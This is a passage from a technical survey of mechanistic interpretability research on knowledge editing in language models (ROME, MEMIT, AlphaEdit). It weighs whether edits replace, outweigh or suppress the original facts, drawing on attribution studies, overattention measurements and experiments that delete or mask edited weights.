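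When McGrath and colleagues replaced an attention layer's output, later layers made up part of the loss in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more, as layer 20 did when the output of layer 18 was replaced. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less once an attention layer that promoted that answer was gone. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, can't be the cause, because the model was trained without it.

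Backup components of this kind would support the stronger-signal account, since they could keep the original answer available after an edit. But McGrath and colleagues removed outputs at the last position, whereas an edit changes the subject token. A backup head that reads the edited token may retrieve the new answer. A backup can preserve the original answer only if it uses information the edit hasn't changed, such as from an earlier layer, another token or the head's own matrix.

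The late MLPs push down whichever answer is leading, which in a successfully edited model is usually the new one. The same feedback would then work against the edit and might even help the original answer, so these MLPs support downstream suppression less than they appear to. Studying an unedited model cannot show whether an edit changes what they respond to.

Copy suppression is a more specific process. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identifies it in one attention head of GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model. For example, given the text "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love", copying a word already in the text. The head detects this prediction, attends back to the earlier "love" and lowers the word's logit, making "war" more likely.

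The head's weights fit this description. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token is among the ten whose scores it lowers most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except copy suppression, 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions remained. Copy suppression can also produce self-repair. If an experimenter removes the components that copy a word, the head has nothing to suppress and stops lowering that word's score. In a task where the model completes a sentence with the right name, two such heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

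This shows that a model can contain a head dedicated to lowering particular answers. But the head can only lower an answer that is already in the text. It can't lower "Seattle" on the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", so copy suppression doesn't explain how an edit wins on a plain question. It could matter when a context names one of the answers. If the context names the original answer, copy suppression would tend to lower it. The opposite happened in the Biden example, so either copying was stronger there or something else brought the answer back.

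Newer models may have a more general form of correction. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Qwen2, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. The average cosine similarity between the outputs of neighbouring layers was about −0.2, and a layer corrected more when the previous one contributed more. The next layer might therefore partly weaken an edited value, and this too would mostly hurt the new answer. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, where ROME works well, so successful edits can't generally depend on it.

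### How an edit can lose late in the network

Late restoration is one explanation for failed edits. Xie and colleagues linked superficial edits partly to attention heads in late layers that write the original answer back into the residual stream. The new answer can score higher than the original in the middle layers and still score lower at the output.

This fits all three accounts because the heads could get the original answer from different places. Under replacement, they could copy it from the prompt. If the edit only added a stronger signal, they could get the old association from components that still carry it. Under downstream suppression, the prompt could weaken the overattention and let the heads retrieve the answer again. Finding a head that writes "Biden" therefore doesn't show where the head got it. Neither would removing the head and seeing the new answer return, though that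 would show that the head mattered for that failure.

### What each account predicts

The table gives the answer each account predicts when something changes after a successful edit. An equals sign marks cells in the same row where accounts predict the same answer, so the answer alone can't distinguish those accounts.

| Change | Replacement | Stronger signal | Downstream suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
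| Different wording of the subject that weakens the key match | Original returns (=) | Original returns (=) | Original returns (=) |
| Context that names the old answer | Original can return through copying (=) | Original can return through copying and leftover support (=) | Original can return through copying or weaker overattention (=) |
| Removal of the strongest weight directions, if these contain the edit | Original returns (=) | Original returns (=) | Original returns (=) |
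| Blocked late attention to the subject | Neither answer has much support | Original returns if it has another route (=) | Original returns if it has another route (=) |
| Multi-step question that doesn't name the edited subject | Original can feed the next step (=) | Original can feed the next step (=) | Original can feed the next step (=) |
| Further training that weakens the edit | A third answer is likely | Original returns (=) | Original returns (=) |

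The rival accounts agree about the effect of removing weights. If a large ROME edit dominates the strongest directions of the edited matrix, removing those directions leaves something close to the original matrix, which still returns the old value. The original answer would then come back even if the edit had fully replaced it in the running model. The same caution applies to *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which reverses many edits with a single mask over the edited weights. A more demanding test would remove the edited layer's whole output at the subject token, including both old and new values, and compare the result with the same removal in the unedited model. If the edited model still gave the original answer, other components would have to be supporting it.

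When a context names the old answer, an experimenter could replace it with a different answer of the same type as a control. If copying were the only cause, the model should switch to the control answer about as often as to the old one. If it switched to the old answer clearly more often, that would suggest that it still associates that answer with the subject, provided the two answers are about equally common.

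Blocking late attention can distinguish the three accounts only if the experimenter chooses carefully which connections to block. If the blocked heads are the only route for both answers, all three accounts predict that both will weaken. If the original answer has another route, replacement predicts a different result from the other two accounts. Late restoration also complicates the test, because on a prompt where the edit fails, blocking the heads that restore the original answer should strengthen the new one.

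In multi-step questions, an edit's effect depends on where the edited fact enters the computation. The prompt "The country of the city where the Space Needle stands is" names the edited subject, so the subject's key can trigger the edit. Other questions describe the subject without naming it, so the model has to infer it along the way. *ACE* (2025) treats such unnamed subjects as signals that activate later parts of the computation, and builds on an earlier finding that editing deeper MLP layers improves multi-step answers. If the subject emerges only after the edited layer, the edit can't be triggered under either account. An old answer in this case would show that the model also stores the fact elsewhere, which rules out complete erasure but not replacement within one layer.

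Replacement's most distinctive prediction concerns further training, and the early evidence is mixed. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) proposes that an edit is concentrated in the changed layer, while knowledge from pretraining is probably spread over several. If so, further training should damage the edit first and let the original answer return. But *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) describes a model that lost the new answer "Philadelphia" and gave "London" rather than the original "Paris". Its examples suggest that models often fall back on a common word of a similar kind. This seems to fit replacement better, but the training could also have damaged whatever was left of the original association, and these are individual cases that the researchers examined by hand.

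The stronger-signal and downstream-suppression accounts have the same answer in every row. Telling them apart requires measuring the original answer's logit before and after the edit and identifying which components changed it.

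## Measurements of which components support each answer

Telling the accounts apart requires measuring how much each layer of the edited model contributes to each answer. Researchers can do this by running the model on the edited question and recording what every attention and MLP layer adds. Two studies from 2026 both found that attention in later layers contributes most to the new answer, but their results seem to conflict on whether MLPs suppress the original answer.

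### Attribution before and after an edit

Cao and colleagues use neuron-level knowledge attribution, which they apply to whole attention and MLP layers. At the last token of the prompt, they take the residual stream $h$ just before a component $c$ of layer $l$. They then calculate how much adding the component's output changes the log-probability of a token $y$:

$$C_{l,c}(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c_l) - \log p(y \mid h)$$

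The probabilities come from the logit lens. Cao and colleagues calculate the score in the edited model and in the unedited one, then subtract:

$$\Delta C_{l,c}(y) = C^{\text{edit}}_{l,c}(y) - C^{\text{base}}_{l,c}(y)$$

A component supports the new answer more after the edit than before if $\Delta C$ for that answer is positive, and it supports the original answer less if $\Delta C$ for that answer is negative.

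The state after one component is the state before the next. When we add up the scores of all the components, everything therefore cancels except the log-probability at the end and the one at the start. Both models start from the same token vector, so

$$\sum_{l,c} \Delta C_{l,c}(y) = \log p_{\text{edit}}(y) - \log p_{\text{base}}(y)$$

If an edit makes the original answer less probable, the components' scores for that answer must add up to a negative number, so some components will appear to suppress it whichever account is right. The method can still show where in the network the change happens.

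Cao and colleagues tested GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing. In-context editing puts the new fact in the prompt, along with 16 worked examples, and leaves the weights unchanged. For each method, they compared about 50 successful edits with about 50 failed ones. They used only facts that the unedited model answered correctly, and they restored the original weights after every edit.

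In the successful edits, the original answer was suppressed mainly in the middle layers. MLPs barely promoted the new answer in GPT-2 XL and promoted it modestly in LLaMA2-7B, so most of the new answer's gain came from attention.

The attention result was almost inevitable, at least for ROME and MEMIT, and all three accounts predict it. What these edits write at the last subject token can reach the last position only through attention. An attribution at the last position therefore assigns credit to the heads that bring the new value there, and none to the MLP that wrote it at the subject token.

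Comparing successful with failed edits also partly restates the outcome, because successful edits raise the new answer further and their scores for it must therefore add up to more.

"Suppress" here covers both reduced support for the original answer and active suppression of it. Suppose a middle MLP added 2 to the original answer's log-probability before the edit and adds 0.5 afterwards. Its $\Delta C$ is −1.5, even though it still supports the original answer. A component that was neutral before the edit and now subtracts 1.5 has the same $\Delta C$. Replacement predicts the first change, but only the second is active suppression.

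In-context editing produced a qualitatively similar pattern in GPT-2 XL. This method changes no weights, so the old association is certainly still in the model, and the pattern can appear when nothing has been erased. But in a model that had lost the old fact, attention would also raise the new answer and the original would have less support. Finding the pattern after a ROME edit is therefore not evidence for or against erasure.

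### The edited signal and the heads that read it

*One Mask to Rule Them All* measures contributions in logits for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL and the three-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.2. In GPT-2 XL, the MLP that ROME edited contributed 4.55 to the logit of the new answer, about 35 times the baseline of 0.13. Attention's contribution jumped in the layers immediately after that MLP.

In LLaMA-3.2, the edited layer's contribution grew only modestly, and attention's contribution rose sharply much later, at layers 19 to 21. MEMIT produced a similar delay in GPT-2 XL. The edited layers, 13 to 17, each contributed a little more than before, and attention's contribution spiked at around layers 25 to 35.

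The paper interprets these spikes as overattention. But a head's contribution depends on two things. If a head gives the subject token $s$ a weight of $\alpha_s$, and $x_s$ is the normalised vector it reads there, the subject's contribution to the logit of the new answer is roughly

$$\alpha_s \; u_{o^*} \cdot (M x_s)$$

where $M$ is the head's own matrix. Overattention would increase $\alpha_s$. An edit that puts far more information about o* into $x_s$ would increase the contribution as well, even if $\alpha_s$ stayed exactly the same. Replacement predicts that kind of increase, so a spike in attention's contribution can't tell us whether the heads are reading the subject any more strongly.

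Yao and colleagues saw one attention head switch from "controller" to "Intel" after a ROME edit, using the prompt "Platform Controller Hub was created by". It is a mover head, which attends from the last token to the subject and carries information back to the last token. "Intel" became the top-ranked token by the end of layer 15, where the head is located.

"Controller" is part of the subject's name, so the head seems to have read from the subject both times but extracted different information. This fits replacement well, but it is a single, unusual case, because the unedited head was repeating a word from the prompt. Nothing suggests that the model associated the product with a different company before the edit. If it didn't, the edit had no competing stored fact to replace or suppress.

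Yao and colleagues also edited GPT-2 Medium at layers 6, 12 and 18 with fine-tuning and ROME, and compared the layers at which the new answer's rank improved. With fine-tuning, the rank improved abruptly at the edited layer. With ROME, the answer reached its best rank a few layers later, as we would expect if attention first has to move the new value from the subject to the last position.

The measurements in *One Mask to Rule Them All* have a similar problem, because GPT-2 XL gave the original answer an average probability of only 4.5% before editing. After ROME edits, it gave the new answer 86.6%. The model probably had no firm original answer in most cases, which is common with CounterFact. If the original answer's logit hardly changes after an edit, that may be because the answer had little support to begin with. Cao and colleagues' filtered facts are better suited to testing whether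 edits remove that support.

For LLaMA-3.2, the probabilities are so low that they are hard to interpret. The original answer averaged 0.0025% before editing, and the new one averaged 0.02% after ROME. Either the model would rarely have produced these answers as its next token, or the experiment scored tokens that don't match how the model writes them. The late rise in attention shows up across 1,000 facts, but its connection to the answer the model would give is uncertain.

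*One Mask to Rule Them All* also doesn't specify which token position its readings come from. If they come from the last subject token, they describe an intermediate signal rather than the support each answer has at the output.

### Whether later MLPs suppress the original answer

Cao and colleagues conclude that MLPs help suppress the original answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* finds that MLPs after the edited layer contribute in broadly similar ways to the original and new answers, and concludes that these MLPs continue to process the original knowledge. Part of this disagreement comes from the units.

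A log-probability depends on every token in the vocabulary:

$$\log p(y) = z_y - \log \sum_t e^{z_t}$$

A component that raises the new answer's logit increases the sum on the right, which lowers the original answer's log-probability even if the component doesn't change the original answer's logit. In a hypothetical state, o has a logit of 12, o* has a logit of 15 and all other tokens are negligible. The table shows three components that could act on this state next.

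| What the component does | Logit of o afterwards | Logit of o* afterwards | Score for o | Score for o* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 to o* | 12 | 17 | −1.96 | +0.04 |
| Takes 2 from o | 10 | 15 | −1.96 | +0.04 |
| Adds 1 to o and 3 to o* | 13 | 18 | −1.96 | +0.04 |

All three components get the same scores. Each seems to suppress the original answer and contribute almost nothing to the new one, which is how Cao and colleagues describe the MLPs in GPT-2 XL. But only the second component lowers the original answer's logit, and the third raises it.

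The table describes a late stage, where the new answer already leads. Cao and colleagues find the suppression in the middle layers, where other tokens may still be ahead at the last position. If they are, the new answer's logit has less influence on the sum, so this exact confusion is less likely. But an MLP that raised whichever tokens were leading would lower the original answer's score in the same way, and the score's definition does not correct for this.

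Logits avoid the problem, but a single token's logit means little except in comparison with others, because adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability. If late MLPs contribute equally to both answers, they don't change the margin between them. Equal contributions also don't show that the MLPs contain the original fact, because the two answers are usually of the same type. An MLP that raises the logit of every city by the same amount would produce matching curves for Paris and Rome without containing anything about the subject.

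Subtracting one answer's score from the other's removes the shared sum:

$$C_{l,c}(o^*) - C_{l,c}(o) = \text{change in } (z_{o^*} - z_o)$$

This change in the margin means the same thing in both studies' units. Neither study reports it component by component for the edited and unedited models, though Cao and colleagues' scores are enough to calculate it. Calculating it would show which components moved the model towards the new answer. Telling whether a component promoted the new answer or suppressed the old one would still require the two logits themselves, measured against a baseline such as the average logit of other answers of the same type.

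The two findings may well both be correct. Suppose a middle MLP adds 3 logits to the original answer and 1 to the new one before the edit, then 1 to each afterwards. The original answer gets less support than it did in the unedited model, but the same support as the new answer in the edited model. This is closer to replacement than to downstream suppression, because the MLP no longer favours the original answer but does not lower its logit either.

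The claim of similar contributions applies only to layers after the edited one, whereas Cao and colleagues include every layer. Even within those later layers, the edited LLaMA-3.2 is an exception, with a burst of MLP activity at layers 20 to 22, just after attention's contribution rises.

In GPT-2 XL, the layers edited by MEMIT contributed more to both the original answer and the new one after editing than before, which counts against the idea that these layers directly suppress the original. A vector that promotes one language or city may also promote similar ones. If the original answer's probability still falls, either the new answer must rise much further or something later in the model must lower the original.

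### Growth of the edited layers' outputs

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, offer a version of the stronger-signal account that they call importance hacking. Repeated editing increases the norms of the edited matrices, so the vectors they write get longer. The final vector is a sum, so its direction moves closer to that of a contribution as that contribution gets longer. If $s = ka + b$, the angle between $s$ and $a$ shrinks towards zero as $k$ grows. The edited layers could then override what other parts of the model contribute, including the old fact.

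Gupta and colleagues made 10,000 edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100, changing layers 4 to 8. They then ran the model on 30,000 examples from Wikipedia and compared the length of each component's output with the total length of all the outputs. The last row of the table gives the share of all 10,000 edits for which the final model preferred the new answer.

| Measure in Llama3-8B | Unedited | AlphaEdit | MEMIT |
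|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8's share of total output length | About 1% | 7% | Almost 40% |
| Size of edited matrices compared with the original | 1 | About 2 times | More than 10 times |
| New answer preferred | – | 72.7% | 49.7% |

After MEMIT, the five edited layers together accounted for 85% of the total length. But MEMIT also had the lowest success rate, with the new answer winning only about half the time. If growth made edits work, we'd expect MEMIT to have a high success rate, so growth on this scale looks more like accumulated damage.

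Results from ENCORE, Gupta and colleagues' remedy, also show that edits can succeed without greatly changing the residual stream's balance. ENCORE adds a penalty on the size of the weight change to MEMIT and stops the search for the new value once the new answer is the most probable token. After 10,000 edits, the edited layers' output vectors were close in length to those in the unedited model, and the new answer won in 88.8% of cases.

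It is unclear how much of this applies to a single edit, because the measurements come from ordinary text after thousands of edits, and a vector's length doesn't show which answer the vector makes more likely. A single ROME edit might produce a long vector for its own subject but barely change the average length over Wikipedia text.

Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-2 XL gave facts from its original training an average probability of 0.39. After edits made one at a time with EMMET, a version of ROME that can handle batches, it gave the new answers 0.98. Stopping the search as soon as the new answer became the most probable lowered this to 0.47. The usual edit thus gives the new answer much more support than the model's original facts have, because the search continues after the new answer is already the most probable.

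The new answer can win on the edited question without this excess. The excess may still make the edit harder to dislodge, because a larger lead can survive a weaker match between the prompt and the edit's key. Gupta and colleagues found that early stopping usually improved results on reworded prompts, but they measured this after 10,000 edits, when gentler edits also do less harm to earlier ones. Whether early stopping makes isolated edits more fragile is still an open question.

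### From contributions to causes

These scores and lengths describe what components added during a completed run. Because of self-repair, other components may compensate if even a large contribution is removed. Two measurements can also rise together because of a common cause. For example, an edit that writes a very strong signal at the subject might both attract more attention and make the new answer more probable, without the extra attention affecting the answer.

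Cao and colleagues followed up their attribution with an experiment on models with unedited weights. While GPT-2 XL answered a question, they shifted the attention or MLP outputs in a range of layers towards those the model produces for prompts that express the new fact. Shifting the attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer for 98.3% of 120 facts, while shifting the MLP outputs in the same layers did so for only 3.3%. Shifting the attention outputs in layers 0 to 25 did so for at most 18.3%.

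Changing the attention outputs in the middle and late layers is therefore enough to change the answer, even though every weight that supports the original answer is still in place. This shows that a model can give a new answer without the old association being replaced. ROME and MEMIT may not work this way, since the experiment sets the attention outputs directly and bypasses the edited MLP. The failure with MLPs might also be because this method of shifting outputs doesn't suit them well.

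The best causal evidence about attention strength concerns the damage edits do to other facts. In *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) edited GPT-J with ROME using 1,683 facts, such as one that moves the Eiffel Tower to New York. They counted how often the model still ranked the correct answer above the new one on questions that the edit should not affect.

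| Question | Unedited | After ROME |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the Louvre? | 82.4% | 79.5% |
| The same, after a sentence placing the Eiffel Tower in New York | 62.0% | 30.4% |
| What colour is the Eiffel Tower? | 79.7% | 11.9% |

Most of the damage occurs when the text mentions the edited subject. An MLP edit can cause this without changing the attention matrices, by changing how strongly attention heads attend to the subject. Each head sets that strength by comparing a vector from the last position with one from the subject token, and the edit alters the subject token's vector.

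Unlike the two studies of contributions, Wang and colleagues measured these strengths directly. The more the last token's attention changed, the more probable the new answer was on questions where it was wrong. The correlation was 0.49 for questions preceded by the edited fact and 0.62 for questions about another property of the subject. Extra attention to the last subject token in the most affected head predicted this probability better than changes in attention to other tokens did.

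They then tested the connection with interventions. In one, they copied outputs from the edited model into the unedited one, using questions preceded by the edited fact. The full edit lowered the correct answer's probability by 5.26 percentage points. Copying MLP outputs from six layers reproduced up to 4.59 points of this drop, and copying attention outputs from six layers reproduced up to 3.74. These add up to more than the total because the same disturbance passes through the MLPs first and then through attention.

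In another experiment, the researchers ran the edited model but gave ten consecutive layers the attention strengths saved from the unedited model. The probability of the wrong answer fell most when those layers were in the middle and upper parts of the model, by up to 54.0% on one type of question and 89.6% on the other. Since the model could still read the edited vector, this shows that the changed attention strengths cause much of the damage.

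On these questions, overattention makes the new answer win where it shouldn't. Limiting overattention during editing tests whether it also makes the new answer win on the edited question. Wang and colleagues did this by adding a penalty that kept the most affected heads close to their original attention strengths. Across five models and five editing methods, the penalty improved scores on the two kinds of damaged question by up to 130.9% and 295.8%, while edit success fell by only 0.19%.

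If edits depended on overattention to beat the original answer, restricting it should have reduced edit success far more than it did. This result seriously weakens the claim that overattention is the main mechanism, but it isn't decisive. The penalty applied only to selected heads, so others could have compensated, and the search may have found a different new value that worked within the limit. Edit success also doesn't show whether the original answer's logit recovered. *One Mask to Rule Them All* tests its causal claim with a different intervention, removing some of the edited weights and checking whether the original answer returns.

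## Removing parts of the edited weights

If an edit had erased the original answer, deleting parts of the edited matrix should not bring that answer back. Three studies have tried such deletions, and in most cases the original answer returned. This is strong evidence against erasure, but much weaker evidence about how the new answer replaced the original in the model's output, because an edit is an addition to the old matrix, and removing it restores what was there before.

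### Why an edit can dominate a matrix

Singular value decomposition rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W' = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$$

The $u_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to each other, and so are the $v_i$. The singular values $\sigma_i$ give the sizes of the components, from largest to smallest. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes each component as a separate mapping from input to output. It multiplies the amount of the incoming key that lies along $v_i$ by $\sigma_i$ and outputs the result along $u_i$.

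ROME's update is a column times a row, so it has the same form as one of these components. We can write it as $s\,ab^\top$, where $a$ and $b$ have length one and $s$ is the size of the update. Two standard inequalities then limit the singular values of the edited matrix:

$$\sigma_1(W') \ge s - \sigma_1(W), \qquad \sigma_2(W') \le \sigma_1(W)$$

If $s$ is more than twice the largest singular value of the original matrix, the edited matrix has one component larger than any in the original. As $s$ grows, this component gets closer to the update. A smaller update mixes with the pretrained components, and no single component matches it.

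When the edit is very large, deleting the top component leaves approximately

$$(I - aa^\top)\,W\,(I - bb^\top)$$

This is the original matrix with its response to inputs along $b$ and its output along $a$ removed. The vector $b$ points along $C^{-1}k^*$, and the edited subject's key always has some component in that direction, so the deletion can remove a little of the old value along with the edit.

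### Deleting the top components

*Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* uses this idea to undo malicious edits when a defender has only the edited weights and doesn't know which fact changed. The researchers first compared the components of ROME-edited matrices with the updates. The top component had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the update in GPT2-XL and 0.77 in GPT-J, where the second component had 0.45. In LLaMA3-8B, the similarity was 0.20 for the first component and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the next three. The LLaMA3 figures varied a lot between facts, so the edit was not always in the same component.

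They then made 310 single edits from 31 CounterFact relations and deleted the top $k$ components of each edited matrix. The original output counts as recovered if the next token then matches the unedited model's. The table also gives the KL divergence, which measures how far the whole next-token distribution is from the unedited model's and is zero when the two are identical.

| Model | Original output recovered, k = 1 | Best recovery | New answer remains at that k | KL divergence, k = 0 and k = 15 |
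|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 94.5% (k = 11) | 1.3% | 6.04, 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 80.0% (k = 14) | 2.3% | 11.57, 0.22 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 5.5% | 80.0% (k = 15) | 6.5% | 10.07, 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.9% (k = 13) | 26.1% | 8.99, 1.53 |

In GPT2-XL, deleting one component out of 1,600 was usually enough to restore the original output, so most of these edits did not erase what produced it. The other models needed more deletions, as we'd expect from their lower similarities.

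The deletions removed edits more often than they restored original outputs. In GPT-J, the new answer disappeared in about 98% of cases but the original output returned in only 80%, so the model produced a token that was neither of these for nearly a fifth of the prompts. The edit may have damaged the old association in those cases, or the deletion may have, since it also removes pretrained components.

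Some evidence supports the second explanation. The researchers applied the same deletions to unedited matrices and generated five tokens after each of 100 Wikipedia excerpts. As $k$ went from 0 to 15, LLaMA3 produced an average of 1.36 different continuations per excerpt. So the deletions changed the output for up to about a third of the excerpts, even though there was no edit to remove.

The results are more striking for MEND, which trains a separate network to predict the weight changes for an edit. Deleting the top component from each matrix MEND had edited in GPT-J recovered 71% of the original outputs, but deleting the top two recovered only 11%.

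Zhang and colleagues give a reason to expect damage of this kind. When they kept only the largest components of LLaMA3-8B's MLP matrices, which made up 5% of the sum of the singular values, the model retained about 62.6% of its performance on language-understanding tasks. Small random changes also did the most harm when made to the largest components. However, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* found that LLaMA3 performed about as well on six tasks after losing 15 components as it did with the edit in place. Those deletions affected a single matrix, so they could easily change what the model says about a particular subject without affecting its benchmark scores.

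The recovery rates also measure how often the model returns to its unedited next token, which often doesn't answer the question, so they don't show how often facts are recovered. For "The headquarter of Hellenic Army is in", deletion replaced the edited answer, Glasgow, with Athens, which is a real recovery. For "Bruce Fairbairn passed away at", Qwen2.5 gave "the age of" both before editing and after reversal, which counts as a success although the model never named a place. But LLaMA3 originally gave Canada as the singer Doug Paisley's country of citizenship, and after reversal it gave the United States.

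Edits made with other methods were harder to reverse. For single MEMIT edits, the best recovery was about 55% in Qwen2.5 and 75% in Mistral-7B. With AlphaEdit, recovery peaked at 81% in GPT2-XL after deleting 475 components per matrix, and at 64% in LLaMA3 after deleting 2,162, more than half of the components in each edited matrix. The researchers think that AlphaEdit's filter makes the edit less prominent among the top components.

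A related experiment trained one layer of the model to output the new answer using only the edited weights and a meaningless input. This worked at least 88% of the time for single ROME edits but less than 3% of the time for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's edits still change the model's answers, so a new answer can replace the old one without a component much larger than the rest of the matrix. This counts against any version of the stronger-signal account that relies on such a component.

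### Recovery after complete replacement

These results don't prove that the edit suppressed the original answer instead of replacing it, although that is the usual inference. An invented example shows why. Suppose the edited layer outputs two numbers, its support for the original answer and its support for the new one. Before the edit, it outputs (6, 0).

| What the edit does | Added to the output | Output with the edit | Output after removing the edit |
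|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces the old value | (−6, 12) | (0, 12) | (6, 0) |
| Adds a stronger signal | (0, 12) | (6, 12) | (6, 0) |

In the first row, the layer gives the original answer no support while the edit is in place. Removing the edit still restores that answer, because $W' - \Delta = W$ for any $\Delta$. The original answer also returns if later layers were suppressing it. Once the edited layer writes its old output again, later attention heads and MLPs receive their old inputs and compute what they did before the edit.

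ROME is close to the first row by design, since its update subtracts the old value for the edited key.

The deletions show that the edited weights still contained the information behind the original output, so the edit had not erased it. This doesn't establish that the information was active while the model gave the new answer, or that anything had to suppress it.

To test the second claim, an experimenter would leave the edit in place and remove other parts of the model. For example, they could take a successfully edited model and disable attention heads or MLPs outside the edited layer that supported the original answer before the edit. If the original answer's logit then fell further than those of other answers of the same type, those components were still supporting it even though the model ranked the new answer higher. Under the replacement account, the logit should fall little or no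 further than the others.

### Reversing some edits and keeping others

Deleting whole components removes every edit in the matrix. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reverse chosen edits and leave the others in place. They also used only the edited model.

Their method keeps the top components but shrinks individual entries of the vectors $u_i$ and $v_i$ by multiplying each entry by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. Shrinking an entry of $v_i$ makes the component respond less to keys in which that entry is large, so a gate can affect some subjects more than others. The method then rescales every vector to its original length.

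Training adjusts the gates so that the model's next-token distribution on prompts about the chosen facts matches that of a reference model. The original model is unavailable, so the reference is the edited model with its top components deleted. A penalty discourages changes at any token other than the last subject token. The training objective has no term for the edits that should be kept.

The table shows what happened when Jiang and colleagues made 100 ROME edits to CounterFact facts and then reversed 50 of them.

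| Model | Chosen facts matching the original model, before reversal | The same, after reversal | Other edits unchanged after selective reversal | Other edits unchanged after deleting all top components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 21% | 96% | 74% | 21% |
| Mistral-7B | 31% | 84% | 90% | 31% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 28% | 76% | 84% | 31% |

The figures before reversal are well above zero because the test used reworded prompts, on which some edits had never worked. On the exact edited statements, the edited models matched the original in 0 to 5% of cases. MEMIT edits were again harder to reverse. In LLaMA3, 59% of the facts chosen for reversal matched the original model afterward, and only 55% of the other edits stayed the same.

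Edits can therefore share the top components of a matrix and still be partly separable, at least when there are around 100 edits. Much of this separation seems to come from the keys. When Jiang and colleagues dropped the penalty on changes outside the last subject token, the share of other edits that survived in GPT2-XL fell from 74% to 23%.

Jiang and colleagues also used AlphaEdit to edit the chosen facts back towards the reference model's output, which recovered 85%, 81% and 76% of them in the three models. This is useful for repairing models but adds little to the case for suppression. An editor can install almost any answer, so training a model to give its original answer doesn't show that the old association survived. However, the reference model's information about the original outputs came entirely from the edited model's own weights. That is evidence against erasure, but the simpler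 deletions provide the same evidence.

### One mask for many edits

*One Mask to Rule Them All* makes the stronger claim that edits to different facts must rely on a common mechanism if a single pattern of deletions reverses thousands of them. The paper identifies this mechanism as overattention.

Their mask $K$ has one entry for each weight in the edited MLP matrix $W'$. An entry of 1 keeps the weight and an entry of 0 deletes it, so the model runs with $W' \odot K$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. For ROME, the training data consist of 3,000 separately edited matrices. At each step, the researchers insert one of these matrices into the model, apply the same mask and adjust only the mask. The entries range between 0 and 1 during training, and a threshold turns them into zeros and ones afterwards.

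The training loss has three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}} + \max(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}} - 0.10) + \max(0,\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{restoration}} + 3)$$

- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$ is the divergence between the masked model's output and the unedited model's, so it rewards general resemblance to the original model.
- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparsity}}$ is the share of weights deleted, and it adds a penalty only above 10%.
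- $\mathcal{L}_{\text{restoration}}$ is $\log P(o^*) - \log P(o)$. Its penalty disappears once the original answer is about 20 times as probable as the new one.

The test set for ROME has 1,700 other edits from the same ten relations. For MEMIT, the researchers edited 1,000 facts at once, trained a mask on the last edited layer and tested it on a second batch of 1,000. Before masking, the edited models preferred the original answer in at most 7.2% of cases, and usually under 2%.

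| Method and model | Weights deleted | Original preferred, training edits | Original preferred, test edits | Same top token as the unedited model, test edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5 | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
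| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

The MEMIT percentages refer to one layer out of several, so in GPT-2 XL the deleted weights are only 0.9% of all the weights in the edited matrices. Deleting them still reverses most of the edits in a batch, which shows that the edits depend heavily on their last layer. This fits the earlier finding that the last layer's share of the correction has by far the largest effect.

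The mask clearly captures something that many edits share. But it is trained to make the model prefer the original answer, so checking for that preference is an easy test. Unedited GPT-2 XL prefers the original answer in only about 78% of CounterFact cases, going by the efficacy figures from the ROME experiments. The mask reached 82% on the facts selected for its own experiments, so it may be doing more than undoing the edits, although the difference could also come from the choice of facts. Matching the unedited model's top token is a better test, and the mask still does fairly well on it.

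Sharing relations between training and test also makes the task easier. The 3,000 training facts have just 236 different original answers, so the mask could learn something about the typical answers to ten kinds of question. The researchers checked this with 1,000 ROME edits from ten new relations. The original answer won in 77% of cases in GPT-2 XL, a small drop, but in only 59% in LLaMA-3.2, down from 79%. If a mask removed the new answer's advantage and left the model with no information about the subject, we'd expect the original to win about half the time. The GPT-2 XL result is good evidence of a pattern that isn't tied to particular relations, but the LLaMA-3.2 result is much less convincing.

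A common pattern could also come from the editing method rather than from how the model retrieves facts. Every ROME edit to a model uses the same layer and the same matrix $C^{-1}$, and every search for a new value passes through the same later layers. The updates are therefore likely to resemble each other under any of the three accounts. The selective reversals show plenty of fact-specific structure as well.

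### The mask also removes pretrained weight

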